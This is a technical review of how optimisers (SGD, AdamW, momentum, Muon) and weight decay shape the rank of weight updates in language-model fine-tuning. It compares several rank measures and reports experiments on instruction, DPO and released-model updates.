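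SGD can leave a low-rank region only if a tiny singular value grows. In a three-layer network where this singular value has size s in every layer, the gradient that could make it grow is at most proportional to s², because the gradient passes through the other two layers. Weight decay shrinks the singular value in proportion to s. With s = 0.01 and a decay strength of 0.1, and ignoring constants, the gradient is at most 0.0001 and the decay is 0.001, so the singular value shrinks whichever entry SGD draws. Some noise remains in this region, but the part that could raise the rank is too weak to do so.

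SGD enters the region by chance, if it happens to draw entries from only r columns for long enough that weight decay shrinks the parts of the network that serve the other columns almost to zero. This takes about 1/(λη) consecutive steps, where λ is here the strength of weight decay. For a 10 × 10 matrix with λ = η = 0.1, the proof shows only that the probability of a jump to rank one within about 100 steps is at least 10⁻¹⁰⁰, ignoring logarithmic factors. The true probability may be far higher, but waiting times can be "absurdly large", according to the paper.

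It therefore demonstrates the jumps on a 2 × 2 matrix with one missing entry. A three-layer network with a learning rate of 0.2 jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. On a harder version of the problem, all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five three-layer networks did.

The proof assumes that SGD draws entries independently, so it can draw the same few repeatedly. Ordinary training goes through every example once per epoch, which limits how long such a run can last. The theorem also implies that, given unlimited time, the rank falls to one or zero even when the true matrix has a higher rank, so the bias helps only if training stops at the right moment.

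### Whether the noise is necessary

Some of the benefits attributed to SGD noise don't require noise. Chen and colleagues cite work by Geiping and colleagues in which full-batch gradient descent matched SGD's performance once the training loss included an explicit penalty on gradient size. SGD's implicit penalty may still matter, but random batches are only one way to get its effect.

Smith and colleagues tried to separate the effect of random movement from that of the implicit penalty by taking n small steps on each batch before moving to the next. Dividing the learning rate by n keeps the random movement per batch about the same but weakens the penalty. After tuning the learning rate for each method, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.5% with ordinary SGD and 88.8% with n = 16. If the amount of random movement were what mattered, both methods should have performed about equally well.

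*Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD* provides contrary evidence. Over 72,000 steps of training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, small batches gave higher accuracy than large ones, even after the researchers added random noise larger than the gradients. This noise was equally strong in every direction, and it evidently neither replaced nor overwhelmed the benefit of small batches. However, the experiment measured only accuracy, which can improve without any change in rank.

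Noise should have less effect in single-pass training, where the model sees each example only once. The results on label noise apply to training that moves among solutions that already fit a fixed training set, and a model that keeps seeing new data may never reach such solutions. The penalty on gradient variance could still apply, since Dandi and colleagues' derivation doesn't depend on repeated examples.

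### A few thousand steps of fine-tuning

Suppose fine-tuning lasts 3,000 steps at a learning rate η of 0.00001, a common order of magnitude when training all of a language model's weights. With plain SGD, the drift along a valley floor takes about 1/η² steps, which is ten billion here, so the run covers about 0.00003% of that time.

That comparison is misleading for AdamW because AdamW rescales the gradient. If a batch gradient over a billion weights has length 1, a typical entry is about 0.00003. AdamW divides by about that much, which makes its steps about as large as those of plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.3, for which 1/η² is only about 10 steps. The theories don't cover AdamW, and both figures omit constants that depend on the network, so this arithmetic can't rule out an effect.

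The experiments, which are a better guide, suggest that a few thousand steps are too few for collapse. Chen and colleagues observed it after 100,000 steps or more, at learning rates that are large for SGD. The jump after 2,000 steps happened in a tiny problem designed to make jumps visible. The penalty on gradient variance is harder to dismiss because it acts from the first steps, but Smith and colleagues measured its benefits in runs of about 10 million steps. Fine-tuning also usually lowers the learning rate toward the end, when the mean gradient has weakened and a slow pull would otherwise have the most influence.

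In ordinary fine-tuning, even a strong pull toward low rank would act on the weight matrix W rather than on the update. W starts far from low rank, so making it low-rank would take a high-rank update, as in the matrix-recovery runs. In LoRA, the product of the two thin matrices is itself the update. If that product's weaker components collapsed as they do in Chen and colleagues' linear network, the update's rank would fall below the limit that LoRA sets.

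## How a weight matrix's update gets its rank

Fine-tuning is probably too short for a slow bias toward low-rank weights to have much effect. The rank of an update therefore depends mainly on the gradients and on how the optimiser combines thousands of them into one change.

### The gradient of one layer

A linear layer multiplies each vector x that reaches it by a weight matrix W. A transformer does this separately for every token, which is a word or part of a word. During training, backpropagation computes an error signal eₜ for each token t, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that token. The gradient for W is then

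G = e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + …,

with one rank-one term per token, so its rank is at most the number of tokens in the batch. Galanti and colleagues prove the general version for any layer that multiplies several vectors by the same matrix. In a convolutional layer, for instance, the number of image patches replaces the number of tokens.

This bound is rarely useful for language models. Sixteen answers of 500 tokens each contribute 8,000 terms, enough to give a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix full rank. If G is still close to low rank, the terms must resemble one another.

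A slight resemblance among the terms is enough to make G nearly rank-one. Suppose each of the 8,000 terms has length 1, with 1% of its squared length along a rank-one pattern that all the terms share and the rest in a random direction. The shared parts have length 0.1 each and add up to a length of 800. The random parts mostly cancel, leaving a sum of length about 89, so the shared pattern makes up about 99% of the squared size of G. Such a pattern arises when the inputs have a large component in common and the errors tend to point the same way.

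Goyal and Ramkumar (2026), in *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, measured the concentration in a 12-layer transformer that they trained from scratch on web text. Their measure was effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to sum to 1. A matrix with k equal singular values and the rest zero has an effective rank of k. Although each batch held about 520,000 tokens and the model's internal vectors had 768 entries, the gradient's effective rank stayed below about 280 for most of training, compared with about 620 for a random 768 × 768 matrix. The gradients were clearly concentrated, but still spread over hundreds of directions.

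Some of that concentration may come from movement that later cancels out. When the learning rate fell at the end of training, the gradient's effective rank rose under every optimiser, because the largest singular values shrank while the rest stayed about the same. Goyal and Ramkumar interpret the largest singular values as the slope of a valley's steep walls, as in the two-weight example earlier. If that interpretation is right, the most prominent patterns in a single gradient can be a poor guide to the final update.

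### The first gradient and LoRA

In some models of fine-tuning, the first gradient already has the same rank as the final update. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *LoRA-One*, analyse a linear model with pretrained weights W₀ and fine-tuning targets that are exactly (W₀ + Δ)x, where Δ is an unknown matrix of rank r. With squared loss, the first step of full-batch gradient descent is proportional to

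ΔS, where S = average of xxᵀ.

Under the assumption that there are more examples than input dimensions, S is invertible. Multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change rank, so the step also has rank r.

LoRA's update is a product BA, where B starts at zero and A starts at small random values. In this model, the columns of B lie in the span of the gradient's r output patterns from the first step onward. The rows of A start in random directions and turn toward the gradient's r input patterns. If A starts small enough, the number of steps this takes grows only logarithmically with the input dimension.

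Zhang, Liu and Chen looked for the same behaviour in the language model T5-base while fine-tuning it with LoRA to recognise paraphrases. They measured the distance between the leading directions of LoRA's matrices and those of the first gradient, where 0 means that both span the same subspace. The distance fell from about 1 to between 0.2 and 0.4.

They also started LoRA from the first gradient's leading singular directions. Llama 2 7B then scored 28.66 on a set of programming problems, compared with 25.85 from the usual random start. These directions evidently help when the update has to be low-rank, but we can't tell from LoRA's results what rank an unrestricted update would have had.

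In the linear model, full fine-tuning also gives a low-rank update, and gradient noise is not the cause. The gradient on any batch is the part of Δ still to be learned, multiplied by that batch's average of xxᵀ. Every step therefore uses only the r output patterns of Δ, and so does the sum of the steps. The update's rank cannot exceed r, however much the gradients vary between batches.

The low rank comes entirely from assuming that the task needs a rank-r change and that the targets have no error. If each target had a random error ε, the gradient would also include the average of εxᵀ over the examples, and this average normally has full rank.

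### Adding up the steps

In a simple model of a gradient with both a consistent signal and random error, every step adds two things to a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix. One is the same rank-one pattern each time, of size 1, and the other is fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every entry.

After T steps the signal has size T, and the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 0.1√T. The largest singular value of a random square matrix is about the standard deviation of its entries multiplied by twice the square root of its width, so the largest noise direction has size of about 6.3√T.

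| Steps | Signal | Largest noise direction | Stable rank of the update | Singular values above 1% of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.3 | 250 | 99% |
| 100 | 100 | 63 | 83 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 11 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 632 | 2 | 80% |

In a single step, the noise has 10,000 times the energy of the signal and hides it. After 1,000 steps, the signal is five times as large as the noise in its largest direction, and the stable rank has fallen from the noise baseline of 250 to about 11. The mean gradient therefore sets the update's dominant direction, even though nearly all of the gradient energy comes from variance.

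Whether this update counts as low-rank depends on the measure. Its stable rank is about 11, but 94% of its singular values exceed 1% of the largest. The best rank-one approximation captures the whole signal but only about 9% of the update's squared size, and capturing 90% would take about 500 directions. If only the signal affects the model's behaviour, however, a rank-one update would be enough.

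The stable rank also depends on how long the signal keeps the same form. If a model learns one thing and then another, its mean gradient changes during training. Suppose the signal consists of ten rank-one patterns in succession, each lasting 100 steps, whose inputs are perpendicular to one another, as are their outputs. Each pattern reaches a size of only 100, too small to stand out from the noise, and the stable rank after 1,000 steps is about 250. By this measure, the update is indistinguishable from a random matrix, even though every step contained as much signal as before.

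The example spreads noise evenly over the matrix, which is unfavourable to the popular claim that gradient variance produces low rank. Suppose instead that all of the noise lies along one fixed rank-one pattern, as a random push of +100 or −100 at each step, with the same energy per step as before. After 1,000 steps, the noise has typically moved the weights about 3,200 along that pattern, three times as far as the signal has. The update then has a stable rank close to 1, so in this case gradient variance does produce low rank.

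Gradient noise can make a weight matrix's update low-rank only if the noise stays in the same few low-rank patterns and nothing opposes the movement it causes. In supervised fine-tuning, however, the pull toward the minimum and the cancellation of noise over each epoch both reduce the noise's contribution to the update more than they reduce the contribution of a steady signal along flatter directions.

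### Small batches and weight decay

The theorem of Galanti and colleagues is the best-known formal link between SGD and low rank. It depends on the number of examples in a batch, not on the variance of their gradients.

Let λ be the strength of weight decay here, instead of a curvature. For a layer that each example uses once, every SGD step shrinks the weight matrix by a factor of 1 − 2ηλ and adds a batch gradient of rank at most B, the batch size. Following this back over n steps gives

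W_T = (1 − 2ηλ)ⁿ W_{T−n} + (a weighted sum of the last n batch gradients).

The sum has rank at most Bn. The other term contains the starting weights and all earlier updates, and it decays exponentially as n grows. If n is large enough, W is therefore close to a matrix of rank at most Bn. For a layer that processes m vectors per example, the bound is mBn.

To turn this into a theorem, Galanti and colleagues choose an error tolerance ε and look for the smallest n that makes the older part negligible. They assume that the size of W eventually settles, so that the ratio between consecutive steps tends to 1, and they find that this happens in their image networks. After enough training, W divided by its own size then lies within ε of a matrix of rank at most

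mB ln(2/ε) / (2ηλ).

This limit doesn't depend on the layer's width, the data or the starting weights, and it is very loose. One of the paper's test networks had layers 10,000 units wide, batches of six images, a learning rate of 0.1 and a strong weight decay of 0.008. With an error tolerance of 30%, the limit on its rank is about 7,100.

Their experiments follow the predicted pattern more closely than the size of the bound would suggest. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs and counted the singular values above a thousandth of the largest. This count fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. A fully connected network with momentum and a small vision transformer also behaved broadly as predicted.

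The singular values of each layer fell into a large group and a small group, and the size of each group was mostly the same at every batch size. Smaller batches made the large values larger and the small values smaller. So at least some of the measured drop in rank may come from already small singular values falling below the threshold.

Weight decay can substantially lower the rank of trained weights. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that stronger decay reduces rank more, and that too much makes the weights collapse altogether. Networks with very strong decay could still perform well on new data at much lower rank.

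Weight decay is part of the mechanism because it erases what remains of the starting weights. In linear regression, gradients don't change how W responds to inputs perpendicular to all of the training data, so that part of W stays as it was at the start unless weight decay shrinks it to zero. Xu and colleagues show that it shrinks much faster per epoch under SGD than under full-batch gradient descent, because SGD takes more steps in each epoch.

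An earlier version of that work, *The Janus effects of SGD vs GD* (Xu, Galanti and colleagues, 2023), adds that SGD's bias is stronger only when W starts as a random matrix. The difference disappears if W starts at zero, as an update always does.

Fine-tuning is too short for weight decay to erase much of the starting weights. At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ, the learning rate times the decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a decay coefficient of 0.1, this is two parts in a million per step, or 0.6% over 3,000 steps. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ on an 8-billion-parameter model. With the same decay coefficient and number of steps, these rates would shrink the weights by between 0.09% and 3%.

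The theorem requires the contribution of old weights to fade, but here more than 99% of the starting matrix remains. Its formula also gives no useful limit, because with AdamW's rate of decay and an error tolerance of 30%, it would allow a rank of about 950,000 even for a batch of one token, far above the width of any layer. AdamW also rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so the theorem's bound on the rank of each step no longer holds.

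Even over a longer run, weight decay would favour low-rank weights rather than a low-rank update, as would the other slow pulls toward low rank. In the example, decay by itself adds −0.006W₀ to the update, and this term has the same rank as the pretrained weights W₀. Decay would favour small updates only if it pulled the weights back toward W₀ instead of toward zero.

### Momentum

Momentum makes single steps less noisy but has little effect on the shape of the sum of many steps. With the common setting β = 0.9, a steady signal is ten times as large in each step as in a single gradient, while independent noise is only about 2.3 times as large. Consistent with this, Goyal and Ramkumar measured that momentum thinned out the smallest singular values of the gradient.

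With momentum, each gradient also contributes to later steps, and its contributions add up to 1/(1 − β) times its original size. Momentum therefore scales up all the gradients by the same factor, except for the last few of the run. If the sequence of gradients stayed the same, momentum with β = 0.9 would make the update about ten times as large but leave its stable rank nearly unchanged. In real training the gradients also change, because momentum leads the weights along a different path.

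Momentum and Adam have a clearer effect on the balance between sharp and flat directions. Song and colleagues measured this effect with an effective learning rate, which is how far a step moves against the gradient within a subspace, relative to the size of the gradient there. Plain gradient descent has the same effective learning rate in every subspace. They trained their small sentence-classifying transformer with full batches and averaged the effective learning rate over the first 1,000 steps. The nominal learning rate was 0.01 for gradient descent and 0.001 for Adam.

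| Method | Dominant subspace | Bulk subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

Momentum raised the effective learning rate in the bulk about eightfold, close to the tenfold limit for a perfectly steady gradient. It slightly lowered the rate in the dominant subspace, where the slope tends to change sign as the weights cross the valley, so the accumulated gradients cancel.

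Without momentum, Adam's effective learning rate (how far it moves relative to the gradient) was about 14 times as high in the bulk as in the dominant subspace. With momentum, the effective learning rate in the dominant subspace averaged close to zero and fluctuated by about 0.01, so the ratio between the two subspaces means little. Training tended to be faster when the effective learning rate in the bulk was higher.

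These runs used full batches, so they had no gradient noise, and they trained a small network from scratch. If the same pattern holds in fine-tuning, the net displacement is less likely to follow the directions with the largest gradient energy.

### Adam and the rank of a matrix

The dominant and bulk subspaces are sets of directions in the space of all weights, so the table doesn't show how Adam affects the rank of a weight matrix's update. Adam affects that rank by rescaling each weight separately, which *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes as treating a matrix as "a collection of scalars".

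Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every weight moves by the same amount. If the gradient is a single rank-one term exᵀ, the sign of each entry is the product of the signs of the corresponding entries of e and x, so the update still has rank one.

This protection fails once the rank is two. For example, suppose each row and each column of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix is assigned a point on a circle. The row points are evenly spaced, as are the column points, and the two sets are offset slightly so that no row point is exactly a quarter-turn from a column point. If each entry is the cosine of the angle between its row point and its column point, the matrix has rank 2, but the matrix of its signs has rank 500. Most of the new singular values are small, though, so the stable rank rises only from 2 to about 2.5.

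Noise makes the signs of the entries in a single step almost random. In the illustrative model, if the signal is spread evenly, each entry contains a signal of 0.001 and noise of about 0.1, so its sign is only slightly biased toward that of the signal. The matrix of signs has a stable rank of about 250. Over 1,000 steps, the bias accumulates and the random parts partly cancel, so the final update has a stable rank of about 16, compared with 11 under SGD.

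Adam divides each entry by its typical size, not its current size. In the illustrative model, the typical size is nearly the same for every entry, so Adam scales the whole matrix by about the same factor and the stable rank stays near 11. Adam changes the shape of the update only if some weights have much larger gradients than others.

When gradient noise is much stronger in some rows than in others, Adam can undo the concentration on which the popular claim depends. Suppose the gradient is pure noise, a thousand times as strong in ten of the 1,000 rows as in the other 990. SGD's update has a stable rank of about 8, because nearly all the movement is in those ten rows. Adam enlarges the steps in the other 990 rows until they match. This raises the stable rank to about 250 and makes the update as diffuse as a random matrix, even though the gradient variance is still concentrated in ten rows.

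Gradient sizes vary widely in practice. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) calculated the factor by which AdamW multiplies each weight's gradient during reinforcement learning on language models. With a nominal learning rate of 10⁻⁶, these factors ranged from 0.1 to 100, and most were between 1 and 10. The formula printed in the paper could not produce values above 0.01, but the reported range fits standard AdamW, which adds its small constant outside the square root.

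Adam's scaling factors can span a thousandfold range without raising the rank of the update. Multiplying whole rows and columns by constants can't raise a matrix's rank, so the rank can rise only if the factors vary irregularly from entry to entry. In the example with ten noisy rows, the factors follow the rows. The matrix already had full rank, and Adam only made its small singular values large enough to count.

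*Do We Need Adam?* also found that plain SGD can do this kind of training if its learning rate is much higher than AdamW's. On mathematics tasks with an 8-billion-weight model, SGD reached a final reward comparable to AdamW's at learning rates of 0.1 and 1, did worse at 0.01, and crashed at 10. The two optimisers can therefore reach similar rewards even though they weight the entries of the gradient very differently, which is one reason to treat the rank of an update and the success of the training as separate questions.

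### Muon

Muon, a newer optimiser, takes the accumulated gradient of a weight matrix, with singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, and uses UVᵀ as the step. The step therefore has the same size along every singular direction (*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, 2026). In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. AdamW still trains the embeddings, the output layer and the parameters that aren't matrices.

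If a steady gradient has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, the SGD update keeps these proportions and has a stable rank of about 2. Muon gives all hundred directions the same size, so its update has a stable rank of 100. If fine-tuning gradients have a few strong patterns and many weak but consistent ones, Muon should therefore produce updates of much higher stable rank than SGD.

But equal singular values in each step don't guarantee equal singular values in the total update. In the illustrative model, a Muon step without momentum has a stable rank of 1,000, the highest possible. The noisy directions change at every step while the signal stays the same, so after 1,000 steps the total update has a stable rank of only about 14, by an approximate calculation, close to the 11 for SGD. Muon raises the stable rank of the total update when the weaker directions are also consistent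 from step to step.

Muon also can't equalise directions that the gradient lacks. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, study linear regression on a single example, starting from zero. They prove that Muon reaches a solution whose largest singular value is as small as possible, while sign-based descent reaches a different one, whose largest entry is as small as possible. Both solutions have rank one because every gradient comes from the same input.

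Goyal and Ramkumar tested in pretraining whether the weaker directions of real gradients are useful, which bears on whether they are consistent. They modified Muon so that it raised only some of the singular values to 1 and left the others at their original, far smaller size. Raising all but the few largest in each matrix gave a final validation loss of 3.309, compared with 3.280 for ordinary Muon, even though the raised directions held only about 13% of the squared size of the accumulated gradient. Raising only the largest gave a loss of 3.425 at best, even though those directions held up to 96% of the squared size. AdamW with a gradual warm-up of the learning rate reached 3.396.

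So the weak directions were not just noise, at least when training from scratch. This result resembles Song and colleagues' finding that training still progresses without the dominant subspace, but theirs concerns Hessian eigenvectors, while this one concerns the singular directions of separate matrices.

Some of the matrices in this experiment started at zero, so their trained weights are also their updates. When Muon raised only the largest singular values, these matrices never gained much rank, and raising the learning rate made the rank collapse further. So even with the same model and data, the rank of an update can depend heavily on which part of the gradient the optimiser amplifies.

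Other pretraining measurements also mostly show that Muon keeps more directions active. Qu and colleagues trained two models with 561 million weights, one with each optimiser, and the Muon model's attention matrices had a notably higher stable rank. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) found that Muon preserved stable rank in a small language model while AdamW made it collapse. In a matched image model, AdamW did not cause that collapse and gave better results than Muon, so the difference depends on the task as well as the optimiser.

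The most direct spectral evidence for fine-tuning comes from LoRA, which limits the update's rank but still lets the singular values within that limit be more or less equal. *Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization* reports that under Muon the singular values of LoRA's product grow at nearly the same rate, even though Muon equalises the two thin matrices separately. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) compared several such optimisers in a pretraining run built from rank-32 updates. Its method, which approximates a Muon step on the full matrix, kept the spectrum of the weight change more uniform than methods that treat the thin matrices separately.

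A more uniform update is not necessarily better. *From SGD to Muon* (2026) used rank-32 LoRA to fine-tune a model with half a billion weights on school mathematics, and AdamW gave the best results. The paper argues that equalising the singular values amplifies small ones that are probably noise. It also tested an optimiser that automatically adjusts how much it equalises them, in a range from SGD, which preserves their relative sizes, to Muon, which removes the differences. The optimiser settled at a level that reduces a hundredfold difference between singular values to roughly tenfold.

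Qu and colleagues found a related problem when they fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which had been pretrained with an Adam-type optimiser. The model reached 61.7% on mathematics problems with Adam but only 57.4% with Muon. Under LoRA, both optimisers reached about 59.6%. The researchers attribute the gap to a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers, which disrupts what the model learned in pretraining. They found that stronger updates cause more disruption.

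## The measured rank of fine-tuning updates, with and without alignment data

Some researchers who have measured the updates of fine-tuned language models describe them as nearly full rank, while others describe them as strongly concentrated. Much of this disagreement comes from the measures they chose.

### Five measures of rank

Let pᵢ be the share of an update's squared size, or energy, that lies along its ith singular direction. Five measures are in common use:

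- The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least 1% as large as the largest.
- The entropy effective rank is the entropy-based measure that Goyal and Ramkumar applied to gradients.
- The 90%-energy rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the energy.
- The participation ratio is 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …).
- The stable rank is 1/p₁.

If a matrix has k equal singular values and the rest are zero, the 90%-energy rank is about 0.9k and all the other measures equal k. The measures differ more when the nonzero singular values are unequal. A measure that counts directions gives a weak direction nearly as much weight as a strong one, whereas stable rank depends only on how far the strongest direction dominates. The earlier example of a matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1 has a rank of 100 but a stable rank of about 2.

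| Measure | One singular value of 10, ninety-nine of 1 | Random 100 × 100 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 100 | 99 |
| Entropy effective rank | 88 | 81 |
| 90%-energy rank | 81 | 51 |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 50 |
| Stable rank | 2.0 | 25 |

The matrix with one dominant direction is about thirteen times as concentrated as a random matrix when measured by stable rank. But it is more diffuse than the random matrix when measured by entropy effective rank or 90%-energy rank, because its other ninety-nine singular values are all equal.

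Some of this disagreement follows from the formulas. The participation ratio of any matrix is at least as large as its stable rank, so a gap between them is not very informative. Altaf therefore compares each measure with its noise baseline, which depends on the matrix's shape. For stable rank, the baseline is about 25% of the maximum for a square matrix but about 49% for a 4,864 × 896 matrix.

### High rank and concentration in the same update

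In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known early evidence that updates have high rank. They trained all the weights of Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code and computed the 90%-energy rank of the updates. After 0.25 billion tokens, this rank was already 10 to 100 times as high as a typical LoRA rank, and it kept rising with more training. It was higher in the feed-forward modules than in the attention modules, and lower in the first and last layers than in the middle ones.

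These figures are hard to interpret without a noise baseline. In the paper's detailed example, a 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrix, about 2,000 directions hold 90% of the energy of the fine-tuned weights, and the update has a spectrum of similar shape. A random square matrix of that size needs about 2,090. Biderman and colleagues compared the fine-tuned weights with the original weights plus a little random noise. The two spectra look alike, but this is weak evidence about the update because the original weights make up most of both matrices. The training was also continued pretraining on raw code, and Biderman and colleagues warn that instruction tuning might give lower ranks.

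In a single-author preprint of October 2026, Altaf measured the rank of instruction-tuning updates. The main runs fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M on 10,000 instruction examples for three epochs. The noise baseline was the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The table gives the average rank of the updates to the Qwen model's 168 attention and feed-forward matrices, and of the noise baseline, as percentages of the maximum rank.

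| Measure | SFT update | Noise baseline | Pretrained weights | Update's shortfall from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 97.3 | 99.6 | 97.6 | 2% |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.6 | 92.8 | 84.6 | 12% |
| 90%-energy rank | 54.1 | 71.6 | 59.0 | 24% |
| Participation ratio | 38.1 | 75.4 | 53.7 | 49% |
| Stable rank | 9.7 | 43.6 | 17.8 | 78% |

The update is almost indistinguishable from noise by threshold count, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower. Both results are correct because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Its strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% for noise, but most of the energy is in the tail. In the 896 × 896 matrices that compute attention queries, the stable rank is about 29, against about 226 for noise. The average stable rank is still 3.5 times lower than for noise when the strongest direction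 is left out, so a single outlying direction doesn't explain the difference. The threshold used for the count is also arbitrary. The count is 2% below noise with a threshold of 1% of the largest singular value, and 18% below with a threshold of 10%.

A steady signal buried in noise would produce a spectrum like this, as in the earlier example. But low stable rank is common in trained networks, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning made a targeted change. The pretrained weights also have a much lower stable rank than random noise, although in most types of matrix the updates have an even lower one.

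OLMo 2 1B accidentally provides a more striking example of the same point. The Allen Institute for AI publishes this model's separate training stages, and Altaf found that the released SFT model does not descend from the main release of the base model. The cosine between their weights is 0.00. The difference between these two unrelated models still has a stable rank 4.4 times lower than that of noise, almost the same as that of the true SFT update, which Altaf computed from an intermediate checkpoint.

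### The same training on other data

If alignment training affects the rank of an update, instruction data should give a different rank from other text. Altaf tested this by fine-tuning the same model on instruction data, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with the words in each shuffled, keeping the optimiser settings and the number of training tokens fixed. The table gives the average stable rank as a percentage of the maximum.

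| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| Wikipedia | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Python code | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| Python code, with as many steps as instructions | 11.4 | 4.2 |
| Wikipedia with shuffled words | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| Noise baseline | 43.6 | 35.4 |

The stable rank of the instruction-data update is not unusually high or low in either model. In the Qwen model, it is within half a percentage point of the values for Wikipedia and code, and the differences are within the uncertainty across layers. In SmolLM2, it lies between the other two values. The differences there are too large to be due to chance, since a second run with a new seed and new data moved each value by at most 0.03 points.

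The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Python files are long, so the same number of tokens gives fewer training steps, and matching the steps requires about 2.6 times as many tokens. Altaf also computed the loss only on the answers for instruction data, but on every token in the other runs. These differences make it hard to attribute small gaps to the content of the data, but they don't suggest that the comparison missed a large effect of instruction tuning.

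The data had more influence on which directions an update used. Altaf measured the overlap between the spans of two updates' 16 strongest output patterns, on a scale where identical spans score 1 and random spans score 0.02 to 0.04. In SmolLM2, two instruction runs with different seeds and data samples overlapped by 0.51, while instruction and Wikipedia runs overlapped by 0.13. In the Qwen model the figures were 0.32 and 0.22, which means that much of the overlap between the leading directions did not depend on instruction data. These overlaps don't measure what the directions do.

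Shuffled text gave the most concentrated updates, with 9% of the energy in a single direction in the Qwen model and 21% in SmolLM2. Altaf has no explanation. One guess was that the update mainly raises the probability of common words, since word order carries no information in this data. In the later layers, the strongest direction did correlate with word frequency, but so did the strongest directions of the instruction and code updates. The shuffled-text result means that a concentrated update is not evidence that a model has learned something compact and useful.

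### Preference training with the preferences removed

DPO allows a stricter control, because swapping the labels on a pair of answers changes which one the model should prefer without changing the text. Starting from the Qwen SFT model, Altaf trained one model on 10,000 preference pairs and another on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half. On held-out pairs, the model trained on real labels favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time, or 74% with a second seed. The model trained on half-swapped labels did so 51% of the time, no better than chance.

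Learning the preferences contributed almost nothing to the update's shape or leading directions. The updates trained on real labels and with half the labels swapped were equal in size, and their stable ranks were 5.3% and 5.5% of the maximum, about an eighth of the value for noise. The overlap between their leading directions was 0.27, compared with 0.28 between two runs on real labels.

In the half-swapped run, each pair appears once and chance decides which answer counts as preferred, so the preference gradients initially point one way about as often as the other. If the model drifts toward one answer, later gradients tend to push it back. The remaining movement comes mostly from chance imbalances among thousands of opposing gradients, and its shape reflects how the gradients vary from pair to pair. This movement has a few strong directions, which suggests that gradient variance can concentrate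 an update even when there is nothing consistent to learn.

The run on real labels may have been similar. Its average training loss was 0.69, which is the DPO loss of a model identical to its reference. A stronger preference signal might produce a more distinctive update.

This is some of the closest evidence from language models for the popular claim, but it supports only a weak version of it. About 97% of the half-swapped update's singular values are above the 1% threshold, so the update is concentrated but not low-rank. Altaf did not measure the gradients, and the run lasted only 570 steps with AdamW, which rescales gradients. The same process should operate on any data, so it gives no reason to expect alignment training in particular to produce lower-rank updates.

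Altaf's controls cover two small models, and only one of them was used for DPO. They include no reinforcement learning, and the instruction and preference data are general rather than about safety. Training on refusals might give different results if its gradients are more concentrated.

### Released models

Altaf found the same pattern in released models, which commercial and academic developers had trained for longer and on more varied data than Altaf used. The study measured thirteen pairs of checkpoints with up to 8 billion weights. Seven pairs were base models and their instruction-tuned versions, three were successive stages of OLMo 2 1B, and three were models specialised for code or mathematics. The updates had 91% to 99% of full rank by threshold count, but their stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. For Qwen3-8B, the largest model, it was 4.5 times lower, the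 same as in Altaf's own small SFT run.

These pairs do not isolate the effect of alignment data either. The code and mathematics specialists had stable ranks of 19% to 20% of the maximum, which falls between the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models' 5% at 1.5 billion weights and 28% at 0.5 billion. The specialists had also moved much further from their base models, so they differed from the instruction-tuned models in the amount of training as well as its content.

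Wu and colleagues (2025) used released models to argue that post-training (fine-tuning after pretraining) is superficial. By Altaf's account, they measured the entropy effective rank of the weights W, not of the update. It was about 85% of the maximum both before and after post-training, which they took as evidence that little of substance had changed.

Altaf reproduced the measurement and compared the change in effective rank with the change from a random update of the same size. In Qwen3-0.6B, real post-training changed the effective rank by 0.13%, and a random update changed it by 0.5%. Both changes are tiny because no singular value of W can move by more than the largest singular value of the update. A small update therefore leaves the large singular values of W almost unchanged.

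The base model solved 59.5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the instruction-tuned model, tested with its own prompt format, solved 64.5%. After a random update, the base model solved only 4% to 6%, even when the update had the same singular values as the real one. Some of the randomly updated models' answers failed because they ran past the length limit, but only 7% to 8% of the answers they finished were right, compared with 63% for the base model. An update can therefore leave the effective rank almost unchanged whether it produces a working assistant or ruins the model. Post-training may still be superficial in some sense, but measuring effective rank can't establish that.

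### Sparse updates and 16-bit rounding

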